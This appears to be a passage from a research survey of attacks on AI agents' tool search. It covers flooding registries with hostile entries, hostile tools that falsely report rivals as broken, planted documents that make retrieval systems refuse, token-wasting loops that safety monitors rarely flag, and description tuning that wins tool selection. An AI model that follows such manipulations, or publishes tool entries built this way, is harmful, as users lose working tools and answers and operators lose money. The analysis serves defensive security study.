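Jawad and Brunel's experiments used 10,000 candidates, a sampling chance of 0.2 and a quota of five. If *p* is 0.01, the expected number of covers is 20. The exponent is then −15²/40, or −5.625, so the chance that a single target request falls short is at most about 0.0036. The proof adds up the bounds for 100 target requests to bound the chance that any of them falls short.

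| Coverage probability *p* | Expected covers | Failure bound for one request | Failure bound for any of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.29 | None (the sum exceeds 1) |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.0036 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 0.0000002 | 0.00002 |

The guarantee is very sensitive to *p*. At 0.02, the attacker can be almost certain of covering every request five times, while at 0.005 the theorem gives no guarantee for the whole set. The 0.36 in the middle row is also an upper limit on the average number of requests that fall short, so even there the attacker would expect to miss fewer than one in 100. The bound is loose too, because if the coin tosses were independent, the exact chance of failure for one request at *p* = 0.01 would be about 0.00002.

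### What the theorem leaves open

The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, and Jawad and Brunel don't estimate *p*. Their runs at δ = 0.3 reached the quota for every target request, so the model could write suitable entries for those requests. It might not be able to at a much smaller δ, or for a request unlike the others.

The proof requires more independence than the second assumption provides. The ten entries the model writes in each batch all depend on the same sample. If a request is missing from that sample, the model writes none of the ten for that request. One way to repair the proof is to count a batch as a single success if at least one of its entries covers the request. At *p* = 0.01, this gives 19.1 expected successes in 1,000 batches and a failure bound of 0.0054, not much worse than 0.0036.

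Very similar entries within a batch would be a bigger problem. If either all ten or none of them covered each request, the chance of failure would be 0.135. A larger pool would still bring that chance down towards zero, so the similarity would change the theorem's numbers but not its conclusion.

The proof also counts repeated entries separately. A model that wrote the same excellent entry every time would satisfy both assumptions, but the attacker would end up with thousands of exact copies, which a registry can easily reject.

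Even with a perfect pool, the number of entries the attacker has to publish depends on how many requests each entry can cover. If each of 100 requests has five covers in the pool, 500 published entries are certainly enough. Fewer are enough only if one entry can cover several requests, which the theorem doesn't establish. In Jawad and Brunel's experiments on ToolBench, an average of 145 entries per task was enough, so each supplied at least 3.4 useful covers on average. Barman and colleagues cite a guarantee that a greedy method run to completion uses at most 1 + ln *n* times the smallest possible number of entries for *n* requests. For 100 requests that factor is 5.6, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that about 26 better-chosen entries would have been enough.

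The theorem applies only to requests that the attacker already has. A new request may be close to one of these and still not be covered. For vectors of length one, the square root of cosine distance obeys the triangle inequality. If a new request is at distance ε from a covered one, its distance from the entry covering that request is therefore at most (√δ + √ε)². With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.04, this limit is 0.49, which is greater than the average distance to the nearest legitimate tool in seven of Jawad and Brunel's ten tasks.

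That is a worst case. The attack usually carried over to held-out requests from the same tasks, but Jawad and Brunel didn't test it on unseen tasks, where it would probably need many more entries. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that hostile passages making up at most 0.0001% of a collection could reach the top results for most queries about one concept. An attack on a broad mix of topics needed a much larger share.

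### How the choice of δ worked out

Jawad and Brunel tested the link between covering and domination by varying δ on ToolBench and keeping the other settings fixed. These are some of their results:

| δ | Hostile entries published | Share of covered requests dominated | Share of all test requests dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 282 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 203 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.30 | 149 | 94% | 86% |
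| 0.45 | 55 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.60 | 16 | 15% | 14% |

A request counts as covered here if at least five hostile entries lie within distance δ of it. At δ = 0.25, hostile entries dominated every covered request, and the attack failed only on requests that were not covered. At δ = 0.45, an attacker could cover requests with about a quarter as many entries, but the nearest legitimate tool was often within that distance too.

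This fits the average distances to the nearest legitimate tool, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the ten tasks. A threshold of 0.25 is well below all ten averages, while 0.45 is above some and below others. But distances vary between requests, so even at 0.30, which is below every average, a legitimate tool kept its place for 6% of the covered requests.

There is only weak evidence that tasks with more distant legitimate tools are easier to attack. With 30 hostile entries per task, the average distance had a correlation of 0.37 with the domination rate and 0.21 with how often the agent selected a hostile tool. With only ten tasks, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, and Jawad and Brunel call the result suggestive.

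Air quality, fitness plans and route planning all had an average distance of 0.48, but their domination rates were 72%, 38% and 26%. These differences are consistent with the exact condition, which also depends on how close the fifth hostile entry is. When requests are very varied, an attacker with 30 entries may struggle to get five of them close to each request. The correlation between the spread of requests and the domination rate was −0.33, which fits this explanation but is just as uncertain.

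These results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The ten domination rates average 41%, but the rate was 84% in another experiment in the same paper, which used 30 entries on the same catalogue. They can't both be typical of the attack, so the per-task rates are a poor basis for predicting how a particular catalogue would fare.

### Crowding without an attacker

Irrelevant text can outrank the right answer by accident. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) starts from a simple model in which each of *n* irrelevant texts independently has a chance *h* of being closer to the query than the right one. The chance that at least one is closer is then 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which rises with *n*. If the texts are represented by vectors that point in random directions, *h* falls as the number of dimensions grows. With 768 dimensions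 and the right text at a distance of 0.5 from the query, *h* is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so under this model an irrelevant text should never outrank the right one by accident.

Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with random strings of letters and searched it with real queries. Their best-trained 768-dimensional model ranked a random string above the relevant passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings in the index, and for 7.0% with 100 million. Keyword search with BM25 never made this mistake. They attribute the result to real embeddings crowding into a small part of the available space. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this concentration is also associated with greater vulnerability to deliberate attacks.

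Researchers call entries that are unusually close to many requests hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports that hubs appear in 20 to 50% or more of searches, while normal documents appear in 2 to 5%. The normal rate must depend on the size of the collection, since with five slots and 11,759 tools the average tool can appear in only 0.04% of searches.

An attacker can also make a hub, an entry that ranks high for many unrelated queries. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered a single image so that it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. They had full access to the embedding model and could adjust the image's pixels in tiny steps. Words can't be adjusted that way, so tool descriptions are probably harder to turn into such strong hubs.

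Once a hostile entry ranks first for a request, filling the other slots may not be much harder. Four near-copies of it would be about as close to the request, so all five would probably be closer than the nearest legitimate tool. Having five slots instead of one therefore gives little protection if the catalogue accepts near-copies.

Embedding search has another limit that is easy to confuse with crowding. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove that when an embedding has too few dimensions, some combinations of *k* entries can't be retrieved by any query. For every set of five ToolBench entries to be retrievable with a score gap of 0.2, their formula requires at least 18 dimensions, far fewer than the usual 768. They also found that the real requirement can be several times higher than the formula's minimum. This limit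 could make a retriever miss a useful combination of tools without any attack. Domination doesn't depend on it, because the attacker needs only a few hostile combinations to come up repeatedly.

### Why cheap accounts defeat counting

A registry could respond to near-copies by counting publishers instead of entries, but this count, like a count of ratings, is useful only if the accounts belong to different people. Otherwise, what look like tools from five publishers or ratings from fifty users could all come from one person.

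Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), examined this problem for networks of computers that have no central authority. Such networks often protect themselves by giving the same job to several machines, on the assumption that one attacker won't control them all. But a machine sees others only as identities, and one party can present many. Douceur considered the ways in which a network could test whether identities are distinct:

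- It can demand work or storage from each identity. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then present at least ρ identities.
- If it tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computing power for each test and present any number of them.
- It can accept new identities on the word of *q* existing ones. An attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can then vouch for as many false ones as they like.

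Douceur concluded that these tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone checks all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

A tool registry has a central operator, so Douceur's impossibility result doesn't apply to it directly. The operator could insist on one account per person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification of this kind as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, ensuring this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be too expensive for a large system.

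Open registries accept an easier form of proof, which is control of an account or a domain. Douceur pointed out that systems which use domain names as identities implicitly rely on the organisations that assign them, and those organisations don't limit how many domains one party can hold. If a registry allowed each publisher two of the five results, an attacker would need three accounts to fill the list.

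## Experiments that deny the agent a working tool

Domination depends only on distances, but it takes experiments to show how often an attacker could achieve it by writing ordinary tool descriptions. Most of that evidence comes from Jawad and Brunel's ToolFlood attack. An agent can also lose a working tool, or fail to answer, after a successful search. One hostile reply can make it treat the other tools as broken, one planted document can make it refuse to answer, and a deliberately slow tool can use up its time and money.

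### Flooding a catalogue

Jawad and Brunel ran ToolFlood on two research catalogues, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 11,759. For each catalogue they defined ten tasks, such as email validation and route planning, and generated 150 differently worded requests per task. The attacker used 100 of these to write hostile entries, and the researchers kept the other 50 to measure the result. The retriever returned five tools for each request.

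In the main experiment, the attacker added entries until each request it knew about had at least five of them close to it. Jawad and Brunel compared this with random flooding, which adds 200 ordinary-looking entries that target no particular task. They also adapted PoisonedRAG, an attack on document search, so that each hostile entry repeats one known request.

| Catalogue | Attack | Hostile entries | Domination rate | Agent selected a hostile tool |
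|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | Random flooding | 200 | 1.6% | 3.8–4.6% |
| MetaTool | Adapted PoisonedRAG | 100 | 95% | 98.1–98.3% |
| MetaTool | ToolFlood | 171 | 97.2% | 99.0–99.6% |
| ToolBench | Random flooding | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1.0% |
| ToolBench | Adapted PoisonedRAG | 100 | 82% | 90.9–92.0% |
| ToolBench | ToolFlood | 145 | 91% | 94.6–96.1% |

The ranges in the last column cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The numbers of entries for ToolFlood are averages over the ten tasks.

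Random flooding doubled the size of MetaTool and still almost never filled the list, so the placement of entries matters far more than their number. On ToolBench, the 145 well-placed entries for one task made up only 1.2% of the catalogue. Entries written for email validation don't hide route planners, so an attacker who wanted to cover all ten tasks would need about 1,450 entries, or 12% of the catalogue, unless some of them worked for several tasks. Many attackers, though, would be satisfied with disrupting one well-chosen task.

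The attack also worked with far fewer entries. When Jawad and Brunel limited the attacker to five entries, just enough to fill the list, those five took every slot for 31% of requests, and GPT-4o-mini selected one of them for 64%. Ten entries raised these figures to 61% and 81%, and 25 entries to 81% and 93%. PoisonedRAG filled every slot less often at each size, starting at 15% of requests with five entries. A limit of 20 entries per account would therefore stop a single account from running the full attack, but not a smaller version of it.

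The attack requires more entries when the retriever returns a longer list of results. When the attacker planned for five slots and the retriever returned ten, domination fell from 82% to 52%, and selection of a hostile tool fell from 92% to 80%. Planning for ten slots restored domination to 82% but took 311 entries instead of 145.

Writing the entries costs almost nothing. Jawad and Brunel made about 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini for each task, which they estimate cost roughly 25 cents. Choosing the best entries took about ten minutes on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Ministral 3B, a small model that anyone can download, wrote the entries just as well, with a domination rate of 88% for 30 entries, compared with 84% for GPT-4o-mini. An attacker's main expense is thus likely to be getting the entries published and keeping them up.

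### What the attacker has to know

In the main experiment, the attacker measured distances with the retriever's own embedding model, text-embedding-3-small. A real attacker might guess the wrong model, so Jawad and Brunel also tried mismatched models, with 30 hostile entries on ToolBench. Entries built with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a free model with only 22 million parameters, dominated 73 to 87% of requests on three other retrievers. Entries built with the much stronger text-embedding-3-large did slightly worse, at 69 to 86%, even though one of the three retrievers used that model. The lowest figures came from a retriever trained specifically to match requests with tools, but hostile entries still dominated at least 69% of its requests.

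So the attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model a catalogue uses. But all three retrievers use embeddings, so the results may not carry over to pure keyword search, such as the one built into Anthropic's API.

The attacker needs to know roughly what users will ask. Jawad and Brunel tested how precise this knowledge must be by rewriting the test requests while leaving 100 hostile entries in place. Paraphrasing the requests or making them more formal lowered the domination rate only from 89.4% to 89.2%. Padding them to more than 50 words lowered it to 81.2%, and cutting them to eight words lowered it to 78.0%. GPT-4o selected a hostile tool for 83 to 86% of requests in every version.

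All of these requests were synthetic and still belonged to the ten tasks the attacker had prepared for. Real users are less predictable, and an agent halfway through a long job may search for something no attacker anticipated. Random flooding, whose entries weren't aimed at the test requests either, hardly ever worked, which gives some idea of what to expect on unseen tasks. The high success rates are therefore not evidence that 145 entries can take over a whole catalogue.

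A better model can't use a tool that it never sees. GPT-5-mini, the newest model in these tests, selected a hostile tool for 95.0% of ToolBench requests, about the same as the two older models. It could in principle have declined every tool it was offered, but the older models rarely did this.

GPT-4o's abstention rate of 7.0% allows a rough estimate of how much hiding legitimate tools mattered. With 100 hostile entries in the catalogue, 10.6% of lists still contained at least one legitimate tool, and GPT-4o selected a legitimate tool for 8.2% of all requests. It therefore selected a legitimate tool in about 77% of the cases where one was listed. GPT-4o-mini was easier to mislead. In the test with only five hostile entries, it selected one of them in at least 47% of the lists that still contained a legitimate tool.

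An attacker who only wants the agent to choose a hostile tool may not need to hide the legitimate ones. ToolFlood and two earlier attacks that try to win the agent's selection each got GPT-4o to pick a hostile tool for 75 to 77% of requests on MetaTool, using ten hostile entries. ToolFlood hid every legitimate tool for 76% of requests, while the other two did so for 45% and 28%. Hiding the alternatives matters more to an attacker who wants to put a competitor out of business, or who expects the agent to try a second tool when the first gives a poor result.

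The hidden tool's publisher might see a drop in calls but couldn't easily tell an attack from a loss of popularity. A user would at least have seen the task fail, because the hostile tools in these experiments did nothing. If the tools had given plausible false answers, the user wouldn't have seen a failure.

### Figures that don't agree

Jawad and Brunel report domination rates for 30 entries on ToolBench of 84% in one experiment and an average of 41% across the ten tasks in another. Different weighting of the tasks can't explain the gap, because the highest rate for any single task is 72%. Chance can't explain it either, since the standard error for 500 requests is only about two percentage points. The agent also selected a hostile tool more often in the first experiment, at 91 to 93%, than across the ten tasks, where the average was 79%. The paper doesn't explain either difference.

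The domination rate with about 145 entries also differs between experiments, at 82%, 86% and 91%. The 86% comes from the experiment that varied the distance threshold δ. All 18 selection and domination rates in that experiment are even numbers, as one would expect if they came from 50 requests rather than 500. If so, the standard error is about five points, and sampling error could explain the difference between 86% and 91%. The 82% is harder to explain if it comes from all ten tasks.

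GPT-4o selected a hostile tool for 92% of requests when the catalogue had 30 hostile entries, 84.8% when it had 100 and 94.6% when it had 145. The drop between 30 and 100 entries is also odd, and there is no obvious reason for it.

The attack is still credible. Even at the lowest average, a publisher with 30 entries can hide every legitimate tool for two in five requests, and the agent selects a hostile tool for about four in five. But the results for small attacks are very uncertain, so an operator shouldn't treat 84% as the expected rate for 30 entries until someone else repeats the experiments.

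### False reports that other tools have failed

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Allies to Adversaries*, described ToolCommander, an attack that can stop an agent from using legitimate tools while leaving them on the list. The agent must retrieve and call one hostile tool, which then returns a message that the other tools are unavailable or malfunctioning, even though they still work. An agent that relies on this message may give up or switch to a different tool that the attacker wants to promote.

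ToolCommander begins by stealing requests. A hostile tool asks for the user's request as one of its inputs and sends it to the attacker, who uses it to write tool descriptions that more closely match what users ask for. The theft worked for up to 91.67% of the test requests. The stolen requests could also give a ToolFlood attacker the sample that flooding needs, although neither paper tested the two attacks together.

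Wang and colleagues used a version of ToolBench with over 16,000 tools and requests containing the words "YouTube", "email" or "stock". They built the attack on 40% of the requests and tested it on the rest. With a retriever trained on ToolBench, GPT-4o mini gave up in 100% of the relevant cases, a figure highlighted in the abstract. This rate covers only cases in which the agent has already called the hostile tool and the tool that the attacker wants to promote isn't on the list.

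The table shows how much this matters when the requests are unseen and the retriever is the same. Multiplying the first two percentages gives an upper limit on the share of all unseen requests that the false report can block.

| Requests | Model | Agent called the hostile tool | Denial rate once called | Upper limit for all unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | GPT-4o mini | 39% | 100% | 39% |
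| YouTube | Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 13% |
| YouTube | Qwen2 7B | 16% | 75% | 12% |
| Email | GPT-4o mini | 46% | 100% | 46% |
| Email | Llama 3 8B | 24% | 56% | 13% |
| Email | Qwen2 7B | 14% | 90% | 13% |
| Stock | GPT-4o mini | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Stock | Llama 3 8B | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Stock | Qwen2 7B | 15% | 90% | 13% |

These attackers also had full access to the retriever's internal parameters. When Wang and colleagues removed that access, GPT-4o mini called the hostile tool for only 5 to 26% of unseen requests, and the denial rate after a call was at most 28%. Across all unseen requests, the denial rate was at most about 5%. It makes sense that the tool was harder to find, but it is less clear why its false report became so much less convincing, because that part of the attack doesn't depend on the retriever.

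The user would probably notice that the task had failed but blame the wrong tool. If the agent reports that an email checker is down, the user has little reason to suspect the tool that supplied this information. The checker's publisher could correct this mistake, since its logs would contain no call from the agent.

The models in these tests are old and mostly small, and they behaved very differently. When the attacker had full access to the retriever, GPT-4o mini gave up in almost all the relevant cases, while Llama 3 tended to call the attacker's preferred tool instead of refusing. A current model may do better or worse. An agent can easily detect this lie by calling the supposedly broken tool once, but these experiments don't show whether newer models do that without being told to.

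### Documents that make a system refuse

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the best matches to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one planted "blocker" document can make such a system refuse to answer a particular question. One of their motivating examples is a business that wants to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary.

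A blocker has one part that gets the retriever to return it and another that gets the model to refuse. The first part repeats the expected question. In tests, the retriever returned more than 97% of blockers for the intended question and never returned one for a different question. To write the second part, the attacker makes small changes to the text, asks the question again after each change, and keeps those that bring the answer closer to a refusal. The finished text contains no instruction to refuse.

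Unlike ToolFlood, this attack leaves the answer in the model's context, but the user still doesn't get it. The blocker takes one of five places, and legitimate documents fill the other four. Shafran and colleagues checked whether the loss of one document could explain the refusals and found that the blocker's content caused them.

The experiments covered six open models, with 100 questions from each of two collections, one of 2.6 million documents and the other of 8.8 million. Blockers kept the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered, depending on the model, the collection, the embedding model and the kind of refusal. A direct instruction to refuse worked for up to 90% of questions, but only on models that follow instructions found in documents, a weakness that developers are trying to remove.

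Each blocker took an average of 160 rounds, with 32 new versions of the text per round, so the attacker had to edit the document and ask the question about 5,000 times. An operator who keeps logs has a good chance of noticing that. The attacker could avoid detection by preparing the blocker on a private copy of the system, but blockers made for one of the six models worked on another for at most 19% of questions. The attack also relies on the attacker knowing the exact wording of the question, which is realistic for standard questionnaires but much less so for free conversation.

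A user would see the refusal but might not find it suspicious, because language models often say that they lack information or that an answer would be unsafe, and a refusal contains no claim to check. Models that scored higher on an existing safety benchmark were more vulnerable, probably because the benchmark gives some credit for declining to answer. Another drawback of training agents to stop more readily is therefore that they may also be easier to stop when their list of tools is fine.

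In a later version of this attack, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted documents that lead the model to give a fluent answer with no useful content instead of refusing. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", for example, the system discusses the song but cites invented disagreements between sources and never commits to an answer. This happened for over 79% of the questions they tested, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. A language model judged how useful each answer was, so the exact rates depend on its judgement.

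Users are even less likely to suspect an attack here, because an evasive answer looks the same as one caused by a gap in the documents. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can delay the investigation. An operator who counts refusals would see nothing unusual.

There is little evidence on how well newer models resist either attack. Shafran and colleagues prepared blockers directly against GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and succeeded on three, one and three of ten questions, respectively. Zhang and colleagues mainly used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which were already old by 2026, with limited tests on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that their documents worked on commercial models without changes. If so, the documents transfer between models better than the earlier blockers, perhaps because readable text about conflicting sources triggers a caution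 that many models share, while the blockers were tuned to one system.

*DenialRAG* (2026) covers more recent models but counts wrong answers instead of missing ones, so it doesn't show how easily those models can be kept from answering. Planted documents containing direct instructions succeeded for 84 to 92% of questions on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5-mini, and for 91 to 99% on GPT-5.2. On GPT-5.5, the most effective attack presented the false claim as an update. One planted document can therefore still mislead recent models, and newer models aren't always safer.

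### Loops that use up time and money

The last way to deny service is to keep the agent busy. In an early study of this attack, *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tricked agents into repeating an action until they reached their step limit. The agents failed their tasks more than 80% of the time in several scenarios. The attack worked best when the hostile text was in the user's own input, where an outside publisher usually can't put it. A failed task also makes it obvious to the user that something is wrong.

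In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed that sign by letting the agent finish. The attacker runs an MCP server with a tool that the agent has a legitimate reason to call. The server presents the job as a series of steps, makes the agent write a long piece of filler text for each one, and returns the correct result only after the last step. The attacker changes only the text that the agent reads and keeps the tool's name and function the same.

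They tested six open models in a simulator, using 261 ToolBench requests and 203 from a second benchmark. The ToolBench results are below.

| Model | Output tokens per request, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Task success, normal | Loop and task both succeeded, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
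| GLM-4.5 Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The largest increase, 658 times, came from Mistral Large on the other benchmark, where its output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The ratio is high largely because the model normally writes so little. Its total under attack was the lowest of any attacked model on that benchmark. The totals measure the damage better than the ratios do, and they are fairly similar across models.

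Zhou and colleagues say that success under attack stays close to the normal rate. This is true for Llama 3.3, but the gap is 14 points for Qwen3 on ToolBench and 19 points for Llama-DeepSeek on the other benchmark. The last column counts only requests where both the loop and the task succeeded, so some of the gap may come from requests where the agent never entered the loop.

Jawad and Brunel paid 60 cents per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, so the 80,000 tokens in one slow request would cost about five cents. The total would be higher because the agent rereads a growing conversation at each step, and larger models cost more, but an attacker would still need many requests to do serious financial damage.

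Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. The effect on other users may be more important, because people who never used the hostile tool would find their own agents slower. A server keeps intermediate results in memory for all the text its models are processing, and the share of this memory in use rose from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%. As a result, an ordinary workload on the same machines ran at about half its usual speed.

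Someone waiting for an answer would probably notice the delay, since 80,000 tokens take over 13 minutes at 100 tokens a second. But an agent working overnight could finish with a correct result, and nobody would look further until the bill arrived. Automatic monitors that looked for suspicious behaviour or unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, because nothing in them is unsafe in the usual sense. Limits on tokens or tool calls cap the loss from each request, but the attack can still use most of the allowance.

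The best evidence on newer models comes from *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), where the attacker is instead a customer of a company that charges a flat subscription for an agent and pays for the model calls itself. The customer submits a tool for checking whether a background process, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has before ending the task. Other people's changes keep the process from finishing, so the tool correctly returns a pending status each time and the agent keeps checking.

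On five benchmarks of office work, this attack multiplied the number of tool calls by an average of 19.3 for Qwen3.8-27B, 17.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 8.1 for Nemotron 3 Super and 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Every attacked run passed the checks for the original task. Sonnet 5 often stopped on its own when other models continued to the limit. But on a benchmark with a different kind of task, Sonnet 5 had the largest increase of all, from 29 requests to more than 2,700.

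Some of these averages partly reflect the turn limits the researchers chose. Qwen made 40 calls with a limit of 40 turns and 200 with a limit of 200, so it might have continued for much longer without a limit. A company most needs to know how soon an agent gives up by itself, and researchers can't measure that from a run that reaches the limit.

Yu and colleagues also tried three earlier resource attacks on Qwen3.8 and Sonnet 5. Two never doubled the normal number of calls, while the third multiplied it by 2 to 10. This suggests that some older attacks have become much less effective, but Zhou and colleagues' attack wasn't among the three, so its effect on these models remains unknown.

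The customer attack also depends on the customer's instructions. When Yu and colleagues left the status tool in place but gave Qwen the original request, the agent never called the tool and finished in the usual four calls. An outsider who could only publish that tool would therefore not have affected the agent.

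## Experiments that push a hostile tool or skill up the ranking

A publisher who only wants agents to use a hostile tool may need just one well-written entry, as long as the search returns it and the agent picks it. Some experiments on this attack measure whether the entry ranks higher, others whether the agent picks it, and a few whether hostile code then runs. Success rates range from 5% to 96%, largely because the experiments measure different outcomes.

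### Persuading the agent to pick one tool

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that promotes a single hostile tool for one task, such as checking the weather. The attacker knows the task but can't see the tool catalogue, the retriever, the model, the users' requests or the number of results, and can't send test queries. So the attacker builds their own imitation of the system, with invented requests and tools, and writes a description that gets the hostile tool selected in it.

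The description has two parts. One states what the tool does in words close to the likely requests, so that the retriever returns the tool. The other persuades the model to choose it, which only matters if the retriever has returned it. If the retriever returns the tool for a share *h* of requests, and the model picks it in a share *s* of those cases, the agent uses it for *h* × *s* of all requests.

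Shi and colleagues tested the attack on eight models and four retrievers and published it at NDSS, a security conference. On the MetaTool catalogue, the retriever returned the hostile tool for every request. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker's stand-in model and GPT-4o as the target, the agent picked the hostile tool 96.43% of the time. Jawad and Brunel cite the same work as evidence that success can fall when the stand-in differs from the target, but the Llama and GPT-4o result shows that success can remain high. MetaTool is small, though, and getting a hostile tool retrieved is probably harder in a registry with tens of thousands of entries.

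In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied only the agent's choice of tool, without retrieval. For each of ten tasks, they gave the agent five suitable tools from ToolBench, in random order, and 100 requests. The attacker owns one of the five tools and can rewrite its name and description but not its schema. The attacker sees the rival tools, a sample of requests and how often agents call each tool. Over ten rounds, a language model uses this feedback to write new versions of the name and description, and the attacker then keeps the best one.

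Each of the five tools served in turn as the attacker's tool, so the average selection rate without an attack had to be about 20%. For comparison, Sneh and colleagues added the same short passage to every target tool, claiming that the tool was the most effective, well maintained and widely trusted.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed boast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
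| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed boastful passage did better than ten rounds of rewriting on five of the six models. Anyone can write such a passage in a minute without seeing requests or usage figures, so the attacker's knowledge seems to matter less than one would expect from the set-up. Rewriting guided only by usage figures, without knowledge of requests or rivals, still brought DeepSeek's selection rate to about 60%.

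The ToolTweak column probably overstates the attack's success a little. Sneh and colleagues chose the best version of each tool using the same requests on which they report its results, and agents would probably pick it less often on new requests. The attacker also used the same model as the agent. When the models differed, the DeepSeek agent still picked the target about 60% of the time, but agents built on Gemini and Llama typically did so only 20 to 40% of the time.

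These models also favor some tools for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Sneh and colleagues offered them two otherwise identical tools whose names ended in 1 and 2, balancing the order in which the tools appeared. Qwen 2.5 7B picked number 1 in 72.6% of trials and Llama 3.2 3B in 65.6%. In one run, the Gemini model writing the descriptions copied the name of a more popular rival. The software rejected the duplicate, but a registry that allows the same name under different publishers might accept it.

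The third attack is the Attractive Metadata Attack of Mo and colleagues (2025). As Jawad and Brunel describe it, the attacker repeatedly improves a hostile tool's metadata, which looks harmless and follows the required format, so that agents call the tool more often and leak private data to it. The agent chooses from a small set of tools it already has.

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Candidate set | Retrieval tested? | Main result |
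|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | The task only | Top *k*, with *k* hidden from the attacker | Yes | GPT-4o picks the tool for 96.43% of MetaTool requests |
| ToolTweak | Rival tools, sample requests and usage figures | Five tools, always present | No | Selection rises from about 20% to between 34.0% and 81.6% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | Stand-in models that the attacker runs | A small set, always present | Only in Jawad and Brunel's adaptation | GPT-4o picks a hostile tool for 76.6% of MetaTool requests, with ten hostile entries |

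### Winning while the rivals stay visible

To compare these attacks with ToolFlood, Jawad and Brunel added the same number of hostile entries to MetaTool for each attack and had the retriever return five entries. The difference between getting the agent to choose a hostile entry and keeping rival entries out of those five is even clearer with 30 hostile entries than with ten.

| Attack | GPT-4o picked a hostile tool | Domination rate | GPT-4o-mini picked a hostile tool | Domination rate |
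|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 80.0% | 66.6% | 89.8% | 71.4% |
| ToolTweak | 74.0% | 54.0% | 80.0% | 26.0% |
| ToolFlood | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.6% | 90.2% |

With ToolTweak, GPT-4o-mini picked a hostile tool for 80% of requests, although hostile tools filled all five slots in the list for only 26%. It therefore picked a hostile tool from at least 73% of the lists that still contained a legitimate one. An alarm that went off only when one publisher took all five slots would have missed most of the hostile choices.

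Persuasion may not fully explain how often agents chose hostile tools. A list with four hostile tools and one legitimate one counts as undominated, yet an agent picking from it at random would choose a hostile tool 80% of the time. The domination rate doesn't show how many hostile tools the undominated lists contained.

The comparison is rough in other ways too. ToolTweak and the Attractive Metadata Attack each aim to promote one tool, so Jawad and Brunel had to adapt them to publish many. Domination depends only on the retriever, so the same entries would give the same rate for both models. ToolFlood's rates are the same for both, but the other two attacks' rates differ, presumably because the attacker tuned a separate set of entries for each model. With GPT-4o-mini, ToolTweak's domination rate fell from 34% with ten entries to 26% with thirty. Adding twenty entries to the original ten couldn't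 have lowered the rate, so the wording of each set must matter a good deal.

### A few added words in real skills

Saha and colleagues tested ranking and selection separately on 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. For the ranking test, they appended about 20 tokens to each skill's SKILL.md, roughly 1% of the average file. A program tried many additions and kept the ones that moved the file's embedding closest to that of a target query such as "email". It needed the score of each attempt but not the embedding model's parameters.

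On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86.14% of pairs, by an average of 16.4%. But a file can score slightly higher than its original without moving up the ranking, so Saha and colleagues also ranked each altered skill against the top 20 in its category, for a total of about 21 skills per ranking. The table includes text tuned on two other embedding models, BGE base and BGE small, and then tested on OpenAI's.

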